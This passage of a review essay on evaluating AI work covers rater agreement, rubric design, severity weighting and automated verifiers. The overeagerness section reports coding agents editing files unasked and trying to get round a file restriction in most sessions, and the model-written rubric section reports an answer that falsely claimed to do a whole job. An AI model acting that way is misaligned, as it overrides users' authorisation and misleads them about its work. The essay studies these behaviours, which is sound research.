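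These figures are for the average of five experts, so they aren't comparable with the psychiatrists' 0.269. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert. This is still well above the psychiatrists' range of 0.087 to 0.295, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap.

The specialists scored each report using the original patient record and the diagnosis and prescription from the patient's actual care, which together were close to an answer key. The psychiatrists had no such reference, and B remarked that there is "no blood test for a good response". An answer key makes it easier to agree, but it may also lead all five experts to mark down a sound prescription that differs from the one the patient received.

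The reports also varied enormously in quality. One specialised model, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same traditional diagnosis, including one with kidney disease and another with metastatic breast cancer. Any competent expert would score those reports low. Very bad reports raise an ICC because they add real differences in quality between reports, even if the experts are no better at judging the good ones.

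This may also be why the experts agreed more about the AI reports than about the doctors'. The single-expert figures below come from the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Aspect of the report | AI, average of five experts | Doctors, average of five experts | AI, one expert | Doctors, one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.957 | 0.824 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Treatment principle | 0.922 | 0.712 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
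| Prescription | 0.903 | 0.668 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Instructions for use | 0.645 | 0.643 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

On doctors' prescriptions, one expert reaches only 0.29, about the same as the psychiatrists on their best factor. The doctors were all licensed and averaged 13.5 years of practice, so their reports probably differed less in quality than those of the best and worst models. They may also have chosen different treatments that were all defensible, which would give the experts more to disagree about.

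The last row shows that measured agreement depends on the mix of work being graded. For instructions on use, the ICC is about 0.64 within each group but 0.748 when the AI and doctors' reports are combined, even though the experts and their scores are the same. The figure probably rises because several models scored more than a point above the doctors on this aspect, so combining the groups adds large differences between reports. Including a few very weak systems in a benchmark can raise its reported agreement in the same way, even if its graders are no better at separating the leading systems.

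Close agreement also did not guarantee that the scores covered everything that matters in practice. The best models scored higher than the doctors overall, but most leading models prescribed more ingredients and larger total doses. Some prescriptions included expensive herbs or materials from protected animals, such as pangolin scales.

### An unstable reference

Low agreement between professionals creates another problem for anyone testing a verifier. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) built a tool to check whether a proposed code change comes with suitable evidence of testing. It checks four levels, from the original requirement down to individual modules, using an LLM judge for three and a fixed rule for the fourth. In 1,454 matched pairs of changes, the tool found suitable evidence 6 to 18 percentage points more often in changes by AI agents than in changes by human programmers, depending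 on the level.

To test the tool's accuracy, two people independently labelled 25 changes at all four levels, giving 100 labels each. Dautovi and Wu wanted the tool to match the human labels at least 80% of the time on every level, and they set a kappa of 0.61 as the minimum agreement between the two raters. The raters' kappa was 0.154. They then settled their differences in discussion with Dautovi, who had built the tool.

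| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Labels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's agreement with the labels | 24% | 49% | 35% |
| AI agents' lead over humans according to the labels | +2 points | −10 points | −19 points |
| Amount the tool's errors add to the agents' lead | −1 point | +11 points | +20 points |

The tool falls short of 80% on every level whichever labels are used, so it clearly doesn't reproduce these people's judgements. Its apparent bias, however, depends on the labels. It shows almost no bias between agents and humans by Rater 1's labels, but by the labels agreed in discussion it favours agents by 20 points, more than the largest lead it measured in the main comparison. Dautovi and Wu conclude that they can't separate the tool's errors from an unclear concept or inconsistent labelling, and they do not correct their results for a bias whose direction they don't know.

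Unreliable reference labels make a tool's accuracy hard to estimate, as a simplified case shows. Suppose each label is a yes or no, both answers are equally common, and each rater independently gets 70% right. The raters agree 58% of the time, for a kappa of 0.16, almost the same as in *VeeReview*. A perfect tool would match either rater only 70% of the time and fail the 80% requirement. A tool that was right 90% of the time would match a rater 66% of the time, and one that was right 60% of the time would match 54% of the time. The 30-point difference in accuracy becomes a 12-point difference in agreement, which is hard to detect reliably with 100 labels.

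If each item has a right answer and the raters' mistakes are random, more labels would help. If the raters instead disagree about what counts as suitable evidence, there is no single accuracy to estimate for the tool until someone decides whose standard it should follow.

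## How the wording of a rubric changes the score

When professionals hold different standards, whoever writes the rubric chooses between them, sometimes without noticing. For example, a contract review that only points out the low cap on damages passes if the rubric requires mentioning the cap, but fails if it requires proposing a higher one.

### From an expert's view to a list of criteria

Suppose a law firm partner thinks a good review "tells the client what could go wrong and what to do about it". Turning this view into a rubric means deciding which qualities count, how finely to divide them, what scale to use and who should write the criteria.

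Sharma, Zhang and colleagues did this in *ResearchRubrics* (2025) for 101 questions that require an AI system to search the web and write a long report. Their criteria cover six dimensions, including the question's explicit requirements, the use of references and the clarity of the writing. Another dimension covers what a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. One person drafts the criteria for a question, a colleague suggests changes until both are satisfied, and a third person makes the final adjustments. All three have a strong technical background and know the general field, but they aren't specialists in each question's topic, so what counts as an unstated requirement depends on what three generalists expect.

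Splitting a broad quality into small items leaves graders less to interpret, but they still disagree. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional questions, two experts checked answers to 101 tasks against the same yes-or-no criteria and reached a kappa of 0.589. Two of the three LLM judges had an average kappa of about 0.60 with the same experts. This comparison is fairer than the one in BankerToolBench because each figure measures agreement between one grader and one expert.

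Dividing a rubric into smaller items can slightly lower agreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five LLM judges score news summaries, first with the original guidelines and then with the same guidelines split into smaller items. Krippendorff's alpha fell from 0.577 to 0.556. On four US law exams, Nagl found that the most detailed rubric gave the highest agreement with the professor, but asking the model for a separate score on each element added nothing. Small items can also hide how the parts of a review fit together. A memo might earn one point for identifying a risk and another for recommending a change, even though the change does nothing about the risk.

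The scale determines which differences between reviews the score can show. The table applies three possible scales to the low cap on damages.

| What the review does | Points for mentioning the cap | Points for proposing a new figure | Points on a three-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names the cap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Names it and explains the risk | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Names it, explains the risk and proposes a figure | 1 | 1 | 1 |

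Graders will probably agree most easily about whether a review mentions the cap, but that criterion gives a passing remark the same credit as complete advice. Even the three-level scale gives no credit for explaining the risk.

Sharma and colleagues compared two-way grading with three-way grading, which allowed partial credit. The judges' macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight, was about 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of this drop is automatic, because random guessing among equally common verdicts would score 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. A clear gap remains after rescaling the results so that guessing scores zero, with roughly 0.44 to 0.52 for two verdicts and 0.30 to 0.36 for three.

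Graders using a yes-or-no scale still have to decide how to mark partly met items. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges nearly always agreed when human experts marked an item as unmet, but were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they treated partly met items differently. Stating in the rubric whether a partly met item counts as met would remove that source of disagreement.

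Longer scales are harder to define because they have more neighbouring scores to tell apart. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 12 human graders with six LLM judges. Overall, the two groups agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on a scale from 0 to 10, though this varied by task.

### What a task-specific rubric adds

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on building the spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies or assess whether they can repay loans. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 then graded the spreadsheets, once with a short guide to scoring overall quality from 0 to 100, and once category by category with a detailed rubric that a finance professional had written for that type of spreadsheet. The correlation between its scores and human grades rose from 0.204 with the short guide to 0.627 with the rubric.

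The rubric contains knowledge that the short guide lacks. Under the rubric, for instance, a spreadsheet that uses the wrong financial year fails an initial check and scores zero. The rubric also describes what earns 50, 20, 10 or 5 points for using permitted sources, so the judge doesn't have to set its own standard.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a rubric, though. Someone without financial expertise wrote the short guide, so the two versions differ in expert knowledge as well as in length and in how the judge worked through the task. A short guide written by a banker might have closed part of the gap. The sample is also small. If the correlation of 0.627 comes from the 20 AI spreadsheets that humans graded, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.84.

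The human graders used the same rubric, so giving it to the judge also gave the judge their definition of good work, which helps explain the improvement. The higher correlation is therefore good evidence that a rubric can convey people's standard to a program, but not that the standard is right. Even with the rubric, the judge wasn't strict enough. Krumdick and colleagues found that it consistently gave AI work higher scores than the humans did.

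Nagl reviews a study in which GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without a grading scheme and a sample solution. Adding both raised its weighted kappa with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. But the same material lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with them, so even a good rubric needs testing with the model that will apply it.

### Rubrics that models write

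Writing rubrics takes experts a lot of time, so many developers let a model write the criteria. Nagl cites a Chinese legal benchmark in which each task, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much this matters, using 1,147 pairs of AI answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Most of the questions concern general conversation, programming or science. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from each question, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. LLM judges then tried to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric of their own and with the human one. Three of the seven judges show the pattern:

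| Judge | Correct with no rubric | Correct with its own rubric | Correct with the human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges did 22 to 28 percentage points better with human rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves. Generating more rubrics barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per question.

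The models' criteria were often about the wrong things. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched none of the human ones. In one case, a user asked for a program to translate every possible query from one database language into another, which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so, but the model's rubric required particular programming tools that the user had never mentioned. When the model judged answers with its own rubric, it preferred one that falsely claimed to do the whole job over one that honestly covered part of it.

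Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, which describes how they built a verifier for AI systems that operate websites. Models often added requirements that weren't in the task, so a system could do everything the user wanted and still lose points. Over three weeks of development, the verifier's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7. They attribute roughly half of that gain to better rubric design.

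The gap in *RubricBench* is probably wider than it would be on ordinary work, because the benchmark is deliberately weighted towards difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer or better formatted. This also explains how a judge without a rubric can do worse than chance. A model's criterion may be sensible even if it matches nothing on the human list. The senior reviewer kept only criteria that had consensus and removed subjective ones, so the benchmark largely excludes the standards on which competent professionals differ.

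Models can also rewrite a human rubric to make it clearer. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the items on which their five judges disagreed most. They gave it each item, examples on which the judges had split and the judges' explanations, but no human grades. On news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but the correlation between their combined scores and those of human experts did not improve (change of −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets set in advance. The model had no information about how the experts had applied the items, so its new wording could help the judges agree with each other without bringing them closer to the experts.

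### A dispute over what counts as an edit

Even a clear criterion can differ from the one a careful person would apply. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether AI coding agents do more than their users authorise. In one scenario, a simulated user asks only questions, such as why a program is slow, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent changed any files while answering.

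To check the judge, one person labelled ten of these sessions without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on seven, for a kappa of 0.44. In the other three, the judge recorded a violation and the person didn't. The agent had edited only code comments, formatted text or a project background document. The person apparently considered these edits immaterial because they didn't change what the program does.

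Lim and Neo kept the judge's reading. Their rubric covers "editing, creating, or deleting files while answering" and makes no exception for comments or documents, so the judge applied it correctly. It is less clear whether the rubric captures overeagerness. The same paper's broader judge defines overeagerness as actions that *materially* exceed what the user authorised. By that definition, the person had a reasonable case, since many users wouldn't mind a corrected comment.

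But edits to documents can be harmful. In another of Lim and Neo's experiments, agents came across a file they weren't allowed to change. Without further instructions, they tried to get round the restriction in 87% to 94% of sessions. When the project's written instructions prohibited this, two of the three models stopped trying completely. An unrequested edit to instructions like these could therefore change how an agent behaves in later sessions, even though it leaves the program untouched.

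Counting every edit measures how often an agent acts when the user has only asked a question, while counting only material edits measures how often it makes changes that matter to the user. When every edit is counted, Moonshot's Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6.

Lim and Neo estimate that the human labeller would have upheld about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. If that share were the same for every model, the counts would fall to about 17, 8 and 3, and the ranking would stay the same. But if the labeller upheld 40% of the verdicts against Kimi and 90% of those against DeepSeek, their counts would be about 12 and 14, which would reverse their order. Ten labelled sessions are far too few to rule this out.

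Keeping the strict rubric was a sound decision, because a new threshold would have needed its own definition and check against human labels. But because the rubric is strict, the results support the claim that Kimi edits files in response to questions about twice as often as DeepSeek does, not that it makes twice as many changes that users would object to.

### Defensible alternatives and follow-on errors

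A rubric built around one reference answer can penalise a professional who has good reasons for a different conclusion. Under German examination law, Nagl explains, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although they may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. Automated verifiers do have this problem. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases that Nagl helped to build, an LLM judge that compared answers with a reference solution disagreed with human graders most about presentation and about results reached by a different route.

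Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument instead of the result alone. In Harvey's contract negotiation, for example, the reference answer rejects the new termination right. A criterion could require the review to "reject the right" or to "explain what the right could cost the client and give a reasoned recommendation". The broader wording would also give credit to a lawyer who accepts the right in return for a lower price. However, graders must then decide whether the lawyer's reasons are good enough, and they will probably agree about that less often than about whether the review rejects the right.

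Some defensible answers make part of the rubric irrelevant. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and question B is worth six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has no reason to discuss B. Scoring the answer out of ten limits this candidate to 40%, but scoring it out of four allows a perfect mark for much less work. The examiner has to set a rule for such cases in advance.

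Rosset and colleagues leave out criteria that turn out not to apply and divide the points earned by the points still available. Suppose a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. Only one purchase can be appropriate, and both take about the same effort, so it is fair to remove the criterion for the other. In Nagl's example, the same rule would give full marks for completing less than half of the work.

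Follow-on errors raise a similar problem. Suppose a memo misreads a $20 million termination fee as $2 million. Its total for the client's financial exposure is then $18 million too low, and the price reduction it recommends is too small. If the fee, the total and the recommendation are each worth ten points, the memo loses 30 points for one misreading, the same as for three unrelated mistakes. Under German examination law, graders may not penalise the same error again in the steps that depend on it. A grader following this rule would check whether the memo added up its own figures correctly and drew a sensible conclusion from them.

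That rule makes sense for measuring a reviewer's skill, but the client would still negotiate with the wrong figure. Rosset and colleagues handle this by reporting two results. A process score measures how well the system carried out each step, with criteria designed to avoid repeated penalties. A yes-or-no verdict records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Nagl found no study that tested an automated grader of legal answers on either alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

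### Faults that no criterion mentions

A rubric usually covers what an answer should contain better than it covers what could go wrong. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, an LLM judge graded three AI-written rulings from an exam for members of a public procurement appeals board. The judge had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, and gave the rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl suggests that rubrics should define such errors in advance, but nobody has tested whether this would have changed the judge's scores.

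Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the problem directly in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to questions from three medical benchmarks and made copies that each contained one new error. The 13 types of error included a wrong dose, invented evidence and advice to wait when the patient needed care. The model that inserted the errors didn't see the rubrics. A program checked the size and form of each change, and an LLM judge checked that the error could plausibly affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Each benchmark's own grader then used its rubric to score both versions.

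Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, also examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of these reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

Farrow and colleagues summarised how well the scores separated the two versions:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

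A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1, and one that scored every pair as a tie would get 0.5. The best result was 0.599, on OpenAI's HealthBench, which uses criteria from doctors. This means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost (2 × 0.599 − 1 = 0.198). The result on HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks.

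Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, even though the clinicians strongly agreed that these errors mattered. This could happen if a criterion requires an answer to recommend paracetamol but doesn't specify a dose, because an answer with a dangerous dose can then earn the same credit as one with a safe dose.

Several findings suggest that these results come mainly from missing criteria rather than poor grading. On HealthBench, ties were still the most common result when two other models did the grading. Criteria written for a particular question separated the versions better than generic ones (0.61 against 0.54). In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested rubrics that named specific facts on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers. Removing the criteria that checked those facts reduced the AUROC on the hardest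 pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and increased ties from 3.6% to 39%.

The planted errors may differ from those AI systems make on their own. Some ties are also reasonable, because the clinicians thought some of the errors wouldn't affect care. Still, a high rubric score is weak evidence that a medical answer contains no dangerous mistake.

Adding a criterion for each known type of error helps only partly. On a sample of HealthBench answers, the new criteria caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors. But the criteria named the exact type of error to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

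Farrow and colleagues also checked the claims in answers against web search results, using 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. The method selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked the originals for errors, so these flags could be false alarms or could mark real mistakes that the rubrics also missed.

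## Scoring what matters most: severity, omissions and weights

A rubric can list every fault that matters and still favour the weaker review if its points don't reflect how serious each fault is. The choice of points determines which of the two invented contract reviews from the first section scores higher. System X reported the critical change-of-control clause, two of the three moderate issues and one of the six minor ones, while System Y reported every issue except that clause.

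| Scoring method | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Every issue is worth 1 point | 4/10 (0.40) | 9/10 (0.90) |
| Critical 10, moderate 3, minor 1 | 17/25 (0.68) | 15/25 (0.60) |
| Same weights, but a second lawyer grades the clause moderate | 10/18 (0.56) | 15/18 (0.83) |

Y wins easily when every issue counts equally, but X wins when the critical issue is worth ten points. The second lawyer might rate the clause moderate rather than critical because the client's owners have no plans to sell. X would then lose seven points and the lead, while Y would still earn 15 points, even though neither review has changed.

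Lawyers who agree on every grade can still disagree about the winner if they weight the grades differently. Y found one more moderate issue and five more minor ones than X, so X leads only if the critical issue is worth more than those six together. If a moderate issue is worth 3 points and a minor one 1, the critical issue must be worth more than 8. Weights of 10, 3 and 1 therefore put X ahead, but weights of 5, 3 and 1 look just as reasonable and put Y ahead by 15 points to 12. Averaging the two lawyers' weights for the clause gives 6.5, which also puts Y ahead.

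### How far graders agree about severity

Fox and colleagues measured agreement about severity in their study of omissions in clinical notes. They had models list details of each consultation that a note could easily get wrong, such as a drug dose. Other models then graded how much an error in each detail would matter. Without written definitions of the grades, two successive models from the same family gave the same grade to 66% of 171 details, for a kappa of only 0.177. Most of the disagreement was in one direction. One model graded 52 details "supporting", and the other graded 37 of those "critical".

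The researchers then wrote a rubric that grades severity through a series of questions. An error is critical if it would plausibly lead a competent doctor to do something different, or if it removes a safeguard, such as advice on when to seek urgent help. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and anything less is peripheral. A grader unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. Two models using this rubric reached a kappa of 0.662.

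The two comparisons differed in more than the rubric. The second used a pair of models from different families, which graded 683 details instead of 171. The first matched details by meaning across separate lists, so the models sometimes graded slightly different things. When Fox and colleagues repeated that harder set-up with the rubric, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. That is a better estimate of what the rubric achieved, and still a large improvement.

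The rubric also made the grades harsher. On 472 of the details, the share that one model family graded critical rose from 51% to 64%. So adopting the rubric would make a benchmark give more weight to serious errors, in addition to making its graders agree more often.

Two clinicians later applied the same rubric to errors in notes from commercial products, without seeing the existing grades. An independent clinician matched 9 of 12 grades and graded the other three errors lower. A physician who co-wrote the study matched 16 of 20 and graded the other four higher. The samples are small, and the two clinicians graded different errors, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. Still, the physician had little room to go higher, because about 77% of the errors in the full set were already graded critical.

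Neither clinician was ever more than one grade away from the existing grade, but in the contract example a one-grade difference is enough to reverse the result.

### How serious an error must be to count

Before weighting an error, a grader has to decide whether it counts. AI scribes are programs that draft clinical notes from a recording or transcript. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same 142 consultations. Models first proposed thousands of possible errors. Two LLM judges then reviewed the more important ones, under instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled their disagreements. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

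To see how much the standard mattered, the researchers had the judge review the possible errors in about a fifth of the notes again, this time with a lenient instruction. The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same. The share of possible errors that the judge upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. Two of the three products also swapped places in the ranking by share of possible errors upheld.

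The strict judges often rejected an error because it seemed immaterial or followed a documentation convention, not because the note was right. The physician and the independent clinician reviewed 13 of the rejected errors, without knowing that the judges had rejected them, and considered all 13 genuine. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, whether or not the judges had. Reviewers who check flagged errors may tend to agree with the flag.

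Even within this one project, two measures of importance differed. Some notes turned a phrase such as "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. The judges rated only 2 of 44 such errors highly important, whereas 12 were critical under the severity rubric. Anyone designing a benchmark that weights errors by importance would have to choose between them.

### Why judges miss omissions, and what helps

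Severity grades help only if the verifier notices the error. Fox and colleagues suggest that LLM judges miss omissions more often than false statements because a false statement gives the judge a passage to compare with the transcript and an omission does not. They cite earlier research that found the same weakness in language models generally and linked it to the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input but not on text that is missing.

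Telling the judge to look for omissions didn't solve the problem. When one judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, it flagged 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of complete notes. When the instructions also asked whether anything important was missing, those figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. The added instruction mostly made the judge more likely to flag any note, complete or not. Asking the judge eight times and combining the answers didn't produce a usable detector either, nor did using a program to search for better wording.

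Replacing one open question with many closed ones did help. A model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. On one set of pairs, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the complete note always scores higher. Giving the judge a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement, and the separate verdicts for the rest.

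How those verdicts are combined into a decision about the whole note matters just as much. Averaging them makes a single omission hard to detect, because each note had about 38 facts to check and one missing fact lowers the average by less than three percentage points. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%. Fox and colleagues instead flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. Using the same verdicts, this rule caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for the average, when both methods wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete notes.

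On the full benchmark, the rule caught 24.6% of omissions and 39.7% of critical ones, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Extending it to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it then flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Without severity grades, the method would either give a missing allergy too little weight in an average or flag almost any concise note.

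The uncertainty in those grades also affects the rule. When a physician regraded ten of the facts that had triggered it, only one seemed critical at first, but six did after the physician considered more context. All ten still seemed clinically relevant.

A cheaper method asks a single judge to list and check the facts in one step, and lets it reason before answering. It caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost, but its score doesn't identify the missing fact. Both methods missed most omissions. The rule caught none of the 57 cases in which the note repeated the removed fact elsewhere, for example under a different heading. A benchmark also needs a separate check for invented statements, because adding a false claim doesn't remove any true ones, so checking a list of facts is a poor way to find them.

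The rule flagged far more notes when Fox and colleagues tried it on real ones from the commercial scribes. It caught 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission but also flagged 22.4% of those that the strict judges had cleared. Some of the cleared notes probably omitted something important, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower. The researchers build evaluation tools commercially and designed the fact-checking method themselves, but they have published the benchmark and prompts so that others can test the method.

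### Counting defects in code review

Code review benchmarks often count how many known defects a system finds. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 real code reviews that each took at least two rounds. An LLM turned the problems that human reviewers had raised into short defect descriptions, each with a location, type and severity, and two developers checked every description. For each defect, an LLM judge decides whether any of the system's comments identifies it.

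To choose this method, Zheng and colleagues had four senior developers label how many known defects a sample of AI comments had found, then used weighted kappa to compare several metrics with those labels.

| Metric | What it measures | Agreement with the developers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 | Shared wording with the reference | 0.21 and 0.27 |
| LLM quality score | Usefulness, relevance and clarity | 0.55 to 0.60 |
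| LLM defect matching | Whether a comment identifies a known defect | 0.67 to 0.73 |

Shared wording is a poor guide, since two reviewers can describe the same fault in different words. The advantage of defect matching over the quality score is less informative, because the developers were also counting matched defects. If they had labelled which reviews were most useful, the quality score might have done better. The best figure, 0.73, supports using the judge to count known defects, but it is little evidence of whether that count measures how good a review is.

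A simple count of matched defects gives every defect the same weight, and most of the defects in MCR-Bench aren't serious. Blockers, which prevent the change from going ahead, and critical defects, which cause crashes or data loss, make up only 3.25% of the total. A system could miss all of them and still find almost 97% of the known defects. The results for two of the models show the same kind of conflict as the contract example:

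| Severity | Share of defects | Found by DeepSeek V3.2 | Found by GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 22.3% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| Minor | 24.5% | 39.7% | 35.2% |
| Normal | 29.7% | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Major | 20.2% | 44.2% | 46.1% |
| Blocker | 2.3% | 38.6% | 38.8% |
| Critical | 0.9% | 48.1% | 50.0% |

DeepSeek finds more defects overall, but GLM finds slightly more in each of the three most serious groups, so their ranking depends on the weights. With this mix of defects, GLM would lead if each defect graded major or worse counted more than about six times as much as a lesser one. The differences in the serious groups are two points or less and could easily be chance, so they don't establish that GLM is better at finding serious defects.

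Even with weights, the count would not fully measure prioritisation, because it ignores the order of the comments. Suppose two reviews make the same six comments, but one starts with a fault that deletes customer data and the other mentions it after five remarks about variable names. Both get the same score because they match the same defects, although a busy programmer might never reach the important comment in the second.

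Scoring comment quality doesn't fill this gap either. Zheng and colleagues also scored comments for relevance, informativeness and clarity. GPT-5.2's average score rose from 0.72 to 0.88 when run through a code review tool called PR-Agent instead of being given the task directly, but its F1 score for finding defects, which balances missed defects against false alarms, fell from 0.54 to 0.31.

Valid comments missing from the list also lower a system's measured precision, the share of its comments that count as correct. If a system makes five comments and two match the list, its measured precision is 40%. If two of the other three are also valid, its true precision is 80%. Zheng and colleagues left out code changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs, which should reduce the number of serious faults missing from the list. This exclusion helps less with style and design, where reviewers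 may not mention a point simply because it didn't seem worth raising.

About 65% of the known defects concern maintainability, including naming, layout and code organisation, rather than how the program behaves. Yet the researchers attribute 27.8% of false alarms to "over-reviewing", which includes treating optional suggestions as defects. The same suggestion to rename a variable can therefore count as a success or as over-reviewing, depending on whether a human reviewer also made it. Having developers check a sample of unmatched comments would show how many are mistakes and how many are points the human reviewers overlooked or chose not to mention.

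### Errors that should sink a whole answer

Some errors are so serious that no amount of good work elsewhere should make up for them. A weighted total handles such errors badly, as the Polish exam mentioned earlier illustrates. Nagl reports that an LLM judge gave 85 to 90 points out of 100 to three AI-written rulings that the examiners had failed. The original study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), lists the eight criteria that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had to apply.

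Applying the right law and analysing the facts were worth 30 points each. The other 40 points were mostly for structure and language, including 20 for how the ruling was constructed and 5 for legal vocabulary and phrasing. A well-written ruling could therefore earn up to 40 points even if its legal reasoning earned none.

But the weights explain only part of the gap. Even with full marks for structure and language, a total of 85 requires at least 45 of the 60 points for law and facts, so the judge must have been generous about the substance too. Karp and colleagues list invented material, wrong citations and poor reasoning among the systems' weaknesses. The examiners' highest mark, 37, is below the 40 points available for structure and language alone, which suggests that they didn't let good presentation compensate for these faults. The study covers only three rulings, and a current judge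 might come closer to the examiners' marks than GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

A benchmark can handle fatal errors by capping the total score or failing the answer. For example, a ruling that relies on a nonexistent law might be capped at 40 points. Either rule works only if the verifier detects the error. A verifier that awarded most of the points for law and facts might not have applied the cap.

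A benchmark with a high pass mark still needs such a rule. Surge AI sets a 95% pass mark for DAYJOB: Tax, so an answer scored on 20 or more equally weighted criteria can miss one and still pass, even if it misses the tax deadline that the client selling her flat hadn't asked about. This is one example, chosen by a company that sells evaluation services, but the arithmetic applies to any benchmark with a similar pass mark.

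Failing an answer outright for a missed critical issue would close this loophole, but it makes each severity grade more important. In the contract example, System Y fails under the first lawyer's grade, but under the second lawyer's it passes that test and scores 0.83, well ahead of X.

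## How automated verifiers reach a verdict, and where professionals reject it

Severity weights and pass marks help only if the underlying verdicts are right. The verdicts a verifier can get right depend first on what it inspects. A test suite runs the work, an LLM judge reads it, and a verifier agent opens the files and checks them with tools.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, grades AI systems with a *test suite*. The AI system receives a description of the problem and the unfixed code, then writes a *patch*, which is a set of changes to that code. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that human programmers wrote for their own fix. The patch passes if the tests succeed. The tests run quickly and anyone can reuse them, but they check only the behaviour that the programmers thought to test, so a patch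 can pass even if no later programmer could follow its code.

An *LLM judge* can assess qualities that no test covers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one to grade answers to 2,500 medical cases from Chinese practice, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. The judge receives one criterion at a time, with the clinical context and the AI system's answer, and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason. A program then counts the criteria met. If the judge's reply is malformed, the criterion counts as unmet.

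Such a judge works only from the text it receives. For example, a criterion may ask whether the total in a spreadsheet updates when someone changes an input, but the text extracted from the file may show the total without the formula behind it.

A *verifier agent* can open the spreadsheet, find the formula and recalculate the total. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Gandalf and tests it on BankerToolBench, the investment banking benchmark described earlier. For each criterion, Gandalf decides which files to open and which checks to run, then returns a verdict with its reasoning and the evidence it examined. It starts only after the AI system has finished, and it works on a copy so that it can't alter the work it is grading.

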